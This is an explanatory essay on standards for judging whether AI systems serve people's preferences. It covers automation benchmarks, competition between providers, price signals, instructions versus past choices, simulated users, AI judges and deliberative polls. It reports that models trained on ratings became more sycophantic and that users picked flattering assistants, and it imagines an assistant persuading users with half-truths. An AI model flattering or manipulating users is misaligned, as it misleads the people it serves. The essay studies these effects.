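The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved the 16.1% rate, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

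But no client paid for any of the AI agents' work. Past payments determine which jobs enter the test and how much each adds to the total dollars earned, so a $2,000 job counts as much as ten $200 jobs. The AI's work is graded by evaluators or software tests. SWE-Lancer's management tasks come closest to using a buyer's own judgment, because a real manager chose among the same proposals for a real job.

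The price of a job is also a poor measure of its worth to the client. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the 240 projects at more than 6,000 hours of work and over $140,000, or a little over $20 an hour. That rate reflects what freelancers would accept. A client who paid $200 for a shop's logo might have been willing to pay $1,000, and economists call the $800 difference *consumer surplus*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year by early 2026. A standard based on receipts would miss all of that value.

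Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness, but warn that its tasks are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole occupations. The index leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client. This is a serious gap in a test of whether AI does what people want, because much of the difficulty in serving a client is finding out what they meant.

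### Choosing among competing providers

A user whose assistant serves them badly can switch to another. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, competition between providers can produce good decisions even if no provider shares its users' goals. In their model, a user has to make a decision and consults an AI assistant that has information the user lacks. Each provider has its own preference about what the user decides. The providers design their assistants first, and the user then picks the one that will serve them best.

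The main condition is *market alignment*. Let u be how well an outcome suits the user, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let U₁, U₂ and so on be how well it suits each provider. The condition holds if some fixed set of weights, none of them negative and adding up to 1, makes

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε

for every decision the user could make and every state of the world. Here c is a constant and ε is the largest error. In words, a weighted mix of the providers' goals has to come close to the user's goal, even if no single provider's goal does.

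The paper's example is a doctor who consults assistants built by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get well but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose there are two drugs, and half of all patients do better on drug A. These invented scores are for those patients:

| | Doctor prescribes A | Doctor prescribes B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Score for the maker of A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
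| Score for the maker of B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

For the other half of patients, the roles of A and B are reversed. The average of the two companies' scores always equals the patient's benefit, because one company loses whatever the other gains from a biased prescription. Market alignment therefore holds with weights of one half and no error.

Without a rival, each company would build an assistant that always recommended its own drug. Suppose both do so, and the doctor uses the one from the maker of A. The maker of B then scores 0.3 with half the patients and 0.1 with the rest, an average of 0.2. If it makes its assistant honest, the doctor switches to it and prescribes the better drug every time, and the maker of B averages 0.6. If the maker of B later goes back to favouring its own drug, the maker of A can win the doctor back by making its own assistant honest.

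The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose the providers have reached an equilibrium, where none of them can gain by changing its assistant while the others stay as they are, but the user is doing much worse than they would with a perfectly aligned assistant. Any provider could win the user by offering such an assistant. Since none wants to, the change can't raise any provider's score, so it can't raise the weighted average of their scores either. But that average follows the user's own benefit to within ε, so it would have risen. The contradiction shows that in equilibrium the user gets at least

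(benefit from a perfectly aligned assistant) − 2ε

If ε is 0.05, competition costs the user at most 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixes of AI models come closer to a target than single models. They had 100 versions of an AI model, each with a different prompt, rate films and judge ethical scenarios. The best weighted average predicted people's average film ratings with 71% less squared error than the best single version, and matched the target ethical judgments with about 52% less. But those target judgments came from an AI model playing an ordinary person, and the versions differed because of their prompts, not because companies with different interests had built them. The tests also measured average error, whereas the definition of market alignment limits the largest error.

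The condition fails when every provider has the same bias. If they all earn more when users spend longer with an assistant, every weighted mix of their goals favours long sessions, so none can match the goal of a user who wants a quick answer. Market alignment helps when providers have rival interests, as competing drug makers do, but not when the whole industry shares an interest.

Providers also have to respond to one another. In the paper's example, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer advise a judge, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the lawyers' goals add up to the judge's. If each lawyer acts as if it were the judge's only adviser, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict by default. The defence wins acquittals for every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones, the most it can win before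 the judge stops believing it. One verdict in three is then wrong, and the judge averages 5/3 instead of 2.

The theorem's largest assumption is that users have correct beliefs about what each assistant will do for them. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly stylised. In the experiment described earlier, more than half of the people who tried three assistants chose the sycophantic one. If some of them would have been better off with another, competition rewards the company that flatters them. Users can also choose only from what is on offer, so the most popular travel agent will hide the $790 ticket if every agent does.

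The first paper considers a single user. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users who want different things. A similar condition protects every user if each provider can adapt its assistant to each of them, but the protection can disappear if each provider has to offer everyone the same public model. In one example, two users need the same piece of information. The first provider would like the first user to have it but cares more about keeping it from the second user, and the second provider has the same preferences with the users swapped. With public models, both providers can settle on saying nothing useful, so neither user learns anything. With personalised models, each provider has a reason to inform the user it wants informed.

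Even with personalisation, the guarantee can be weaker for some users than for others. Part of the possible loss comes from errors in describing what the providers want. That part grows as providers give a user less weight, and doubles if every provider halves the weight. A company might well give little weight to users it earns little from.

### Do art prices follow taste?

If prices reflected preferences, developers could use sales records instead of expensive human ratings. Ji, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Transaction Prices Reflect Visual Preference?* with 1,596 art prints sold at auction for between €10 and €395. They grouped the prints into 266 sets of six from the same broad price band, and three people ranked every set by eye without seeing the prices.

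Each set contains 15 pairs, which makes 3,990 in all. The two prints had different prices in only 24.2% of the pairs. Most of the rankers preferred the more expensive print in just 34.7% of those pairs, which is below the 50% expected from choosing at random.

The rankers always saw the six images in order of rising price, and they tended to favour the earlier ones. The paper's counts imply that they also preferred the later image in about 34% of the pairs with equal prices. The more expensive print therefore did about as well as any print in the later position, so the result doesn't show that people dislike expensive art. Price seems to have been almost useless for predicting whether people would like a print.

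In this test, two rankers typically agreed on only 62–68% of pairs, and the paper doesn't explain why it left out a fourth person who had also ranked all the sets. The test was also narrow. The prints in a set had similar prices, so the results don't show whether people prefer a €5,000 painting to a €50 print. But there are good reasons to expect prices and taste to differ, and Ji and colleagues point to a work's history, the demand for it and competition among buyers. An auction price also depends mainly on the two keenest bidders, so a print that two collectors love and everyone else dislikes can sell for more than one that everybody quite likes.

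### Whose money counts, and for what

Payments give more influence to people with more money. Suppose one person would pay $50 for an AI system to adopt policy A, and three others would each pay $10 for policy B. Policy A wins by $50 to $30, although three of the four people prefer B. The $50 might reflect a stronger preference, but it might only reflect a larger income. Someone with $10,000 to spare gives up 0.5% of it by paying $50, while someone with $500 to spare gives up 2% by paying $10.

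An economist could reply that the supporter of A could pay each of the others $10 and still be $20 ahead, so nobody would lose. This works only if the supporter actually makes the payments and the others accept $10 to give up B. They may not, because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Researchers can also give everyone the same amount to spend. If the allowance is real money, this only partly solves the problem, because a poorer person has more urgent uses for any money they keep. Tokens that can't be used for anything else avoid this, but then people no longer give up anything they need. These problems don't matter much when comparing how much one person values two answers, since that person makes both bids with the same money.

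Prices also leave out harm to people who aren't part of the deal. An AI agent might reserve tables at ten restaurants and cancel nine of them at the last minute. Its user might willingly pay $5 for the convenience while the restaurants lose $40 in trade. The competition theorems don't help, because their guarantees cover only the people who use the assistants. A government could charge the user a fee or fine for the damage, but somebody would first have to estimate it. When the damage has no market price, as with the wilderness that the Exxon Valdez polluted, that usually means going back to surveys.

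People may even pay for a product that they wish did not exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied this in experiments with American college students, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, TikTok users wanted nearly $60 to give up the app for four weeks while other students kept it. Yet they would have paid nearly $30 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. By the usual measure, the students valued TikTok highly. But part of the money they wanted was compensation for being the only one left out, which they would not need if everyone else left too.

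These results also came from questions about money, so payment itself isn't the problem. A student deciding alone faces a different choice from a student deciding for the whole campus, and ordinary markets record only the first kind. AI products could create similar traps. A job applicant might pay for an AI-written cover letter because rivals have one, even though the applicant would prefer that nobody did. Rising sales of these letters would then be a misleading sign of growing satisfaction.

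Some of the most important prices are hard to interpret even when money changes hands. Economists often use wages to estimate how much people value their lives. Suppose a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more than a safe one. Ten thousand workers in such jobs receive an extra $10 million for one expected death, so the estimate is $10 million per life. But if the workers believe the extra risk is only 1 in 50,000, the same extra pay implies they value a life at $50 million.

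Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, note that people judge small changes in risk badly. Dangerous jobs also differ from safe ones in other ways that affect pay, and the people who take them may have unusual preferences. A hospital that used wages from dangerous jobs to tell a medical AI model how bad a missed illness is would build all these errors into the model's decisions.

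Their alternative is to ask people to choose between two complete life stories that differ in income, length of life and other details, so that no one has to think about small probabilities. More than 3,000 Americans did this, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was given the same choices. The researchers estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in roughly 86–92% of pairs. The amounts of income that its choices traded for a longer life or an easier job were within 50% of the human figures. The human choices were hypothetical, so they have the weaknesses of other stated preferences. Abdel Haq and colleagues offer the model's answers as a complement to human data, which seems right, because using them alone to judge an AI system's decisions would mean comparing one model's estimate of what people want with another's.

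## Do the standards agree when applied to the same people?

Two experiments published in 2026 each applied more than one standard to the same people, so any disagreement between the standards can't be due to differences between the people. In one, participants wrote instructions for an AI agent and also let it learn from their choices. In the other, participants rated, ranked and bid for the same four AI models while researchers recorded how they behaved towards each.

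### Instructions versus past choices

Ellis and Huang, who came up with the traveller's "cheapest flight" example, tested whether people convey their preferences better by stating them or by showing them through choices. They asked 267 American adults to choose between lotteries in 13 pairs. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their earlier choices. They then made 13 new choices, not knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agent. One lottery, picked either by an agent or by the person, paid out real money, so people had a reason to write clearly and choose honestly.

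Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted each person's new choices from different information.

| What the agent saw | Later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's choices, on easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices on harder pairs were enough to match the written instructions. The gap between 71% with the instructions and 74% with 13 choices is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It looks bigger given that an agent could reach 65% without knowing anything about the person, because the instructions added six points to that and the choices added nine. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75%, so the AI agent was probably using most of the useful information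 in them.

A written description can hold nearly all of this information, but people struggled to write one that did. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People wrote "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude wrote "expected" and "value" seven times as often. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the descriptions it wrote did no better than people's own, although it predicted 74% of choices when it used Claude's. However, Claude's descriptions put a person's choices into words, and nobody asked the person whether they agreed with them, so the descriptions are not quite stated preferences.

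The averages don't show how widely people differed. Past choices predicted better for 46% of them, instructions predicted better for 28%, and the rest were tied. Some of that split must be luck, because with only 13 questions a single guess can put one agent ahead. But the gap did vary with how people chose. To illustrate with invented sums, many people prefer a certain $8 to an 80% chance of $11, yet prefer a 20% chance of $11 to a 25% chance of $8. The second pair has the same prizes as the first, with each chance of winning divided by four, so the standard theory of rational choice implies that anyone who takes the $8 option in one pair should take it in both.

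Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals in each person's first 13 choices. People with none were about equally predictable from their instructions and their choices. Each reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions, but by only 2.6 points for the agent with past choices. Perhaps people with more reversals have more complicated preferences, which are easier to act on than to describe.

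People were also poor judges of which agent would predict them better. Before the second round, each person chose one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% chose the agent that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected by chance. 82% chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so most weren't choosing carelessly. But people who chose the agent with instructions thought it was more accurate, although on average it was less accurate for them. Letting users pick their own standard therefore doesn't ensure they get the one that predicts them best.

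All these results depend on Ellis and Huang's decision to score both agents against people's later choices, which treats behaviour as the truth. If someone writes "always take the higher average payout", then gets nervous and takes the safe option three times, the agent that follows the instruction loses three points, and an agent that has learned about the nerves gains three. Yet the person might be happier with the first agent. Past choices also had an advantage because seven of the 13 later pairs were close variations on earlier ones. The experiment shows that past choices predict later choices better than instructions do, but it doesn't show that they are the better guide to what people want.

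The two agents disagreed on a quarter of the later choices. Each choice had only two options, so one agent was right whenever they disagreed, and the overall scores imply that the agent with past choices was right in about 56% of these cases. An agent that has both kinds of information must choose which to follow when they conflict. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of its conflicts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. Ellis and Huang think this difference reflects how the companies train their models, since Anthropic puts more emphasis on users' stated goals. That explanation is plausible but untested. In any case, a user who gives an agent both instructions and a purchase history leaves the choice of standard to the agent's developer, probably without realising it.

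### Four measures of the same conversations

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for conversations. The researchers went back to 530 of the 1,500 people in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's analysis of written wishes for AI. The 530 were born in 52 countries, though about 42% came from Britain or the United States. Each person talked to four models side by side, with the models' names hidden, about four subjects: anything they liked, something tied to their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing.

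All four were versions of Meta's Llama. One was the generic model, and another had a description of the user added to its prompt. The researchers trained a third on the ratings all 1,500 people gave in 2023. The fourth had the same training but also learned a short numerical code for each person.

People picked a favourite after one reply from each model. After at least two more minutes of conversation, they ranked the models and rated each from 0 to 100. They also bid the most they would pay for a week's subscription, up to $10, under the auction rules described earlier. The table compares the models, with ratings and bids measured against the generic one.

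| Model | Favourite after one reply | Rating | Weekly bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings, plus a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |

Choices, ratings and bids all put the models in the same order overall. Measures can agree on average but disagree for individuals, so Kirk and colleagues also checked how often two measures picked the same best model for the same person and subject. Ratings and bids picked the same model 72.3% of the time. The researchers also recorded which model each person wrote to first after the opening replies and how much that person wrote to each model. These behavioural measures matched what people said about the models only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for picking among four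 models at random.

The bids were hypothetical, but the instructions presented the subscriptions as real, and participants learned only at the end that nobody would get one. Some participants may also have bid too much because they misunderstood what they would have to pay. The average bid was $2.96, and each correct answer to a test question about what a bidder would pay was associated with a bid about 50 cents lower. Adjusting for these answers didn't change the gaps between the models, so the bids may show which model people liked better even if the amounts are too high.

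The researchers also turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking that person had given in the same session. The two rankings put the same model first in 68.8% of trials, although people were judging the models by their preferences both times. People's bids therefore agreed with their ratings (72.3%) about as often as their rankings did, which gives no sign that thinking about money brought out different preferences.

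The behavioural signals also have weaknesses. Participants had been told to talk to every model enough to form an opinion, so they couldn't abandon one they disliked. They sent each model about three messages on average, which probably produced many ties. A long message, like a reply on Twitter, may be a correction rather than a sign of interest. Even on average, these signals barely separated the models. People wrote no more to the model trained on everyone's ratings than to the generic one, despite rating it more than four points higher. The low agreement is therefore good evidence against using these signals, but weaker evidence against using behaviour that requires people to give something up, such as cancelling a subscription.

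The poor result for the model with a description in its prompt seems to match Ellis and Huang's finding that descriptions convey less than choices. But this model wrote the shortest replies, and people tended to prefer longer ones. It came first less often than the generic model, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for length. Some of the descriptions also contained little more than facts such as the user's age and job. A stronger model with a better description might well have done better.

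### What people asked for and what they rewarded

In 2025, Kirk and colleagues showed participants the wishes they had written in late 2023. 92% said that these still represented their preferences, even though the share who used AI models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. When invited to edit their answers, 46.8% did, changing 121 characters on average. Some corrected the wording, while others added exceptions to a rule or dropped it. The wish for personalised guidance was the only theme that became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

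It is easier to agree with an old answer than to give the same answer again. A stricter test, like the repeated kidney questions, would have asked participants to write new instructions before seeing their old ones.

Nearly half of the original 1,500 people had asked for truthfulness, but training on the same group's ratings made the models more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, as graded by GPT-5.4. The trained models also acted more like a friend (up 0.63 points) and gave more specific answers (up 0.46).

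Ratings rose with all three traits. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.88 points higher, and each extra point of sycophancy with one 2.25 points higher. Multiplying these figures by how much each trait increased in the trained models suggests that the increase in specificity added about 2.2 points to ratings and the increase in sycophancy about 1.1. These are correlations, so the true effects may differ. But they suggest that sycophancy contributed less to the trained models' appeal than specificity did, and that a developer who trains on ratings will get some of both.

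Participants also rated how acceptable it was for an AI system to learn from different kinds of evidence. Methods that use their instructions or ratings averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that work without asking them, such as reading their chat history or tracking their facial expressions, averaged about 52. People thought chat history would be useful but felt it left them with less control. Even if behaviour proved the best predictor, a company would have some reason to ask people what they want.

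### Letting an AI model play the user

Experiments like these are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. Kirk and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in place of each participant. They gave it the person's demographic details, values and written wishes. In one version, it read the person's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

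The simulated users reproduced the overall result well. The models' popularity scores in the simulations had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the human scores, although that is less impressive with only four models, and the version that read real conversations swapped the top two. The simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals' choices. They named the person's own first choice in 40.1% of trials when they read that person's conversations, and in 32.3% when they held their own conversations. The benchmark is the 68.8% match between people's own ratings and rankings. Always naming the most popular model would have been right in roughly a third of trials, so the simulated users that held their own conversations did no better than that.

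Part of the explanation is that the order in which the simulated users saw the models heavily influenced their rankings. Those that held their own conversations ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last one best in 7.2%, compared with 24.1% and 28.6% for people. The researchers had shuffled the order, so this error affected all four models equally and cancelled out in the totals, but it can't cancel out when the aim is to learn what one person wants.

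The simulated users also conversed unrealistically. They chose stock topics such as universal basic income, while only the real people brought up abortion, British immigration policy or recent news. They scored 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy towards the assistant, compared with 1.2 for people. In the human conversations, a more sycophantic message from either side tended to bring a more sycophantic reply. With simulated users, a more sycophantic message tended to bring a less sycophantic reply. A developer who used simulated users to test whether an assistant and its users make each other more sycophantic would have got the wrong answer.

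GPT-4o is now an old model, and there are more careful ways to simulate people, but other recent studies have reached similar conclusions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and seldom showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did. For example, if a simulated traveller accepted a 14-hour layover without complaint, the booking agent would look better than it is.

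Simulators often match real people's average responses but miss their variety. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), AI copies of survey respondents had similar average scores to the real people but differed less from one another. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks, though combining simulators with different strengths narrowed it. This matters for safety as well as taste, because the users an assistant serves badly may be unusual ones that a simulator never imitates.

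### AI judges

Developers also use language models as judges. A judge compares two answers, usually using written criteria, and picks the better one without imitating a particular person. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that, on subjective questions, well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another.

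*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports a similar result for recent models. People and AI judges compared research ideas and could call a tie. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with a human in 63.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 65.0%, while two humans agreed with each other in 44.0%, though the human figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 58%. Most disagreements involved ties, and people and AI judges preferred opposite ideas in no more than 10% of cases.

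A machine can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it doesn't understand any of them. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge that always picks A will agree with a random person 70% of the time, but will be wrong about everyone in the minority. This kind of agreement makes a judge useful for predicting the result of a public vote, but it is much weaker evidence that the judge can tell what a particular user wants.

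Judges also differ from one another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge repeated its verdict 86% of the time, but different judges agreed only 76% of the time. A developer who switches judges may therefore get a different winner, even if each judge seems reliable. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings. It also notes that judges tend to favour their own text.

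Asking a judge for numbers brings back the problem of preference reversals. According to *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), the preferences researchers get from a language model depend on how they ask and which model they use. The paper recommends checking these preferences against those of real people where possible. A sensible compromise is to have judges screen many answers and people check a sample, especially where the judges disagree.

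### What disagreement can prove

Some disagreement between standards is bound to occur even if they measure the same thing. Suppose each person in PRISM-X had one true favourite among the four models, and that a measure named it with probability a and otherwise named one of the other three at random. Two equally accurate measures, with independent errors, would then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²/3

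If a is 0.85, this comes to 73%, about the same as the agreement between ratings and bids. So ratings and bids could measure the same thing and still disagree this often if each were wrong 15% of the time. But their errors were probably not independent, because people gave both in the same session and may have tried to be consistent. The true error rates could be higher as a result.

Small errors can't explain the results for behaviour. If people's ratings identified their favourite model 85% of the time, the behavioural signals would have to identify it only 31–43% of the time to produce the agreement that Kirk and colleagues found. Either those signals are mostly noise, or they reflect something other than which model people like. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations, but repeating the measurement could. If people kept writing first to one kind of model while rating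 another kind higher, the signal would be tracking something stable.

Even then, the match between two rounds would understate how reliable people are, because some of the difference comes from real changes of mind, as *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) points out.

Agreement between two standards doesn't prove that either is right. In PRISM-X, people's ratings and rankings both favoured longer and more sycophantic answers, so the two could agree partly because they share a weakness. Disagreement shows that one measure can't safely replace another. For example, a company that chose the model each person wrote to most would usually choose a different model from the one that person rated highest. But disagreement doesn't show which measure is wrong, or that people have no real preferences.

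Finding out which is right takes further evidence, which researchers could get by showing people the conflict. An agent could tell a gambler that their instructions favour one lottery and their past choices favour another, and ask which to follow. Ellis and Huang didn't do this, but it would have been a fairer test of the quarter of choices on which their agents disagreed. The answer would still be a stated preference, but the gambler would have given it after seeing both sides of the conflict.

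## Does deliberation give a better standard than everyday opinion?

People often answer surveys, rate replies and buy things without knowing much about their options. A gambler who learns that their instructions contradict their past choices is better able to say what they want. Organisers of deliberative exercises go further by giving people facts, time and discussion with others who disagree with them, and then asking again. Whether the new answer is a better standard depends partly on which preferences we think an AI system should serve.

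### What people would want if they knew more

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), distinguished people's *manifest* preferences from their *true* ones. People show their manifest preferences in their behaviour, even when these rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a fit state to choose. Harsanyi wanted social policy to serve true preferences, except antisocial ones such as malice and envy. A traveller who buys the $640 ticket without knowing that the layover airport shuts at night has a manifest preference for that ticket, but their true preference may be for the $790 one.

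However, a fully informed person may have different needs from the real one. A traveller who knew everything about Washington would have no use for a guidebook, but the real traveller might need one. The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986) by treating the informed person as an adviser and asking what they would want the real person to want. In Railton's example, a man called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

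Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, extended the idea from one person to everybody in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagined a superintelligent AI that would work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we want to be. It would act where people's predicted wishes agreed. He gave the example of a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction but wouldn't get him the diamond he wants.

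These theories define what a decision should match but give no way to measure it. The fully informed traveller doesn't exist, so we can't ask what they want. If we explain the layover to the real traveller, we learn what that person wants after hearing those facts, in that order, from us. Somebody also has to decide which facts are relevant and which reactions are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't settle what counts as a mistake. A machine could predict the informed preference, as Yudkowsky proposed, but we would have nothing to check its prediction against.

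Real deliberation replaces these impossible conditions with modest ones. Participants hear some of the relevant facts, from sources that people on different sides have checked, and spend a day or a weekend reasoning with people who disagree. Researchers can observe what participants conclude and test whether they learned anything, but can't measure how close those conclusions come to what a fully informed person would want.

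### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to study it. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, describe the usual steps:

1. The organisers draw a random, representative sample of citizens and survey their views.
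2. Participants receive briefing materials that the organisers have had vetted for balance.
3. They discuss the proposals in small, structured groups.
4. They put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
5. They answer the survey again.

The organisers then compare the two surveys. Ideally they also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate, because opinions might have shifted anyway, for example after a big news story.

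In a 2017 South Korean poll, a panel considered whether the country should resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among participants who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% before they received any information, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session of discussion. The panel recommended resuming construction.

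The exercise had some value even though the overall result barely changed. People may have switched sides in both directions, and the percentages leave out anyone who was undecided. An opinion that people still hold after three days of argument is also better evidence of what they want than the same opinion given in a quick survey.

Average opinion shifts more in many other polls. Hewitt and colleagues cite research in which participants became better informed and supporters of opposing parties moved closer together on complex policies. They don't claim the same for symbolic issues tied to people's identities.

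### Do AI conversations have the same effect?

Deliberative polls could help us judge how AI assistants influence opinion. An assistant that never changed anyone's mind would be a poor source of information. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* warns that rewarding models for leaving users' views unchanged might lead the models to stop users from changing their minds even when users want to. Hewitt and colleagues propose that an AI system should influence opinion in a similar way to a deliberative poll on the same topic. People can accept this standard without agreeing in advance on which opinions should win.

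To try it out, the researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half were about how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The 4,088 American participants each gave their views on one group of proposals, chatted with an AI model and gave their views again. The model was GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters of participants discussed their assigned topic, for ten minutes on average, and the others talked about travel.

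After discussing the topic, people's answers differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.94 points on a ten-point scale for the political questions and 1.30 points for the chatbot questions. The researchers averaged the shifts for each proposal and compared them with the shifts in the original polls. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the AI conversations too, and this association was significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The people who talked about travel showed no significant association (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

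This is encouraging, but a p-value doesn't measure how close the match was. AI conversations could still have moved people the opposite way from the polls on many individual proposals. The travel group was about a third the size of the other, so a similar association would have been harder to detect there. The match could also simply reflect the models' training data, which probably contains many of the same arguments as the briefing materials.

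The polls reduced disagreement, but the AI conversations showed no sign of doing so. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose after the conversations, by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. Some of that increase may come from answering twice, because the difference from the travel group wasn't significant (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't change significantly after the conversations (+0.03).

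Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could be the cause, since an AI model may agree with a user more readily than a voter from the other party would, but they didn't test this. Another possibility is that people in a deliberative poll all hear one another, which could pull their views together, while each AI user talks to the model separately.

Users' ratings of the models did not predict how the models changed their views. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities, yet the six models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed people's views.

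Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to train models towards the benchmark, because two systems can cause the same shift in different ways. Suppose deliberation had made people keener on a wealth tax. An assistant could score well by persuading every user to support one with half-truths, which is the kind of influence the benchmark should help to catch. Another assistant might do better than the poll by supplying an important fact that the briefing left out, and training towards the poll would penalise it for that. The researchers recommend investigating large differences one at a time, especially where they would benefit the company that made the model. The polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll on it.

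### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project, used AI to help people write a joint statement, which could serve as a standard. The researchers named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

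In a typical session, five people privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. A second predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines those predictions with a voting rule to choose which drafts to show. The members rank these and criticise the winner, again in private. The system then produces revised statements, and the members vote again.

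People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Groups also ended up less divided. The larger side's lead grew by about eight points on average, equivalent to going from a 60–40 split to 64–36. The lead didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation probably mattered.

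Majorities grew more often than minorities did, but the statements didn't simply repeat the majority's view. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. That weight rose to 0.36 after members made their criticisms.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. Over three one-hour sessions, support for making asylum easier to get rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no significant evidence that slanted statements had caused such shifts, though their test could have missed a modest effect.

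The assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually include, so its results show what people could agree on given their existing beliefs. That may be quite different from what they would want if they knew more, since a group that shares a false belief can endorse a well-written statement of it.

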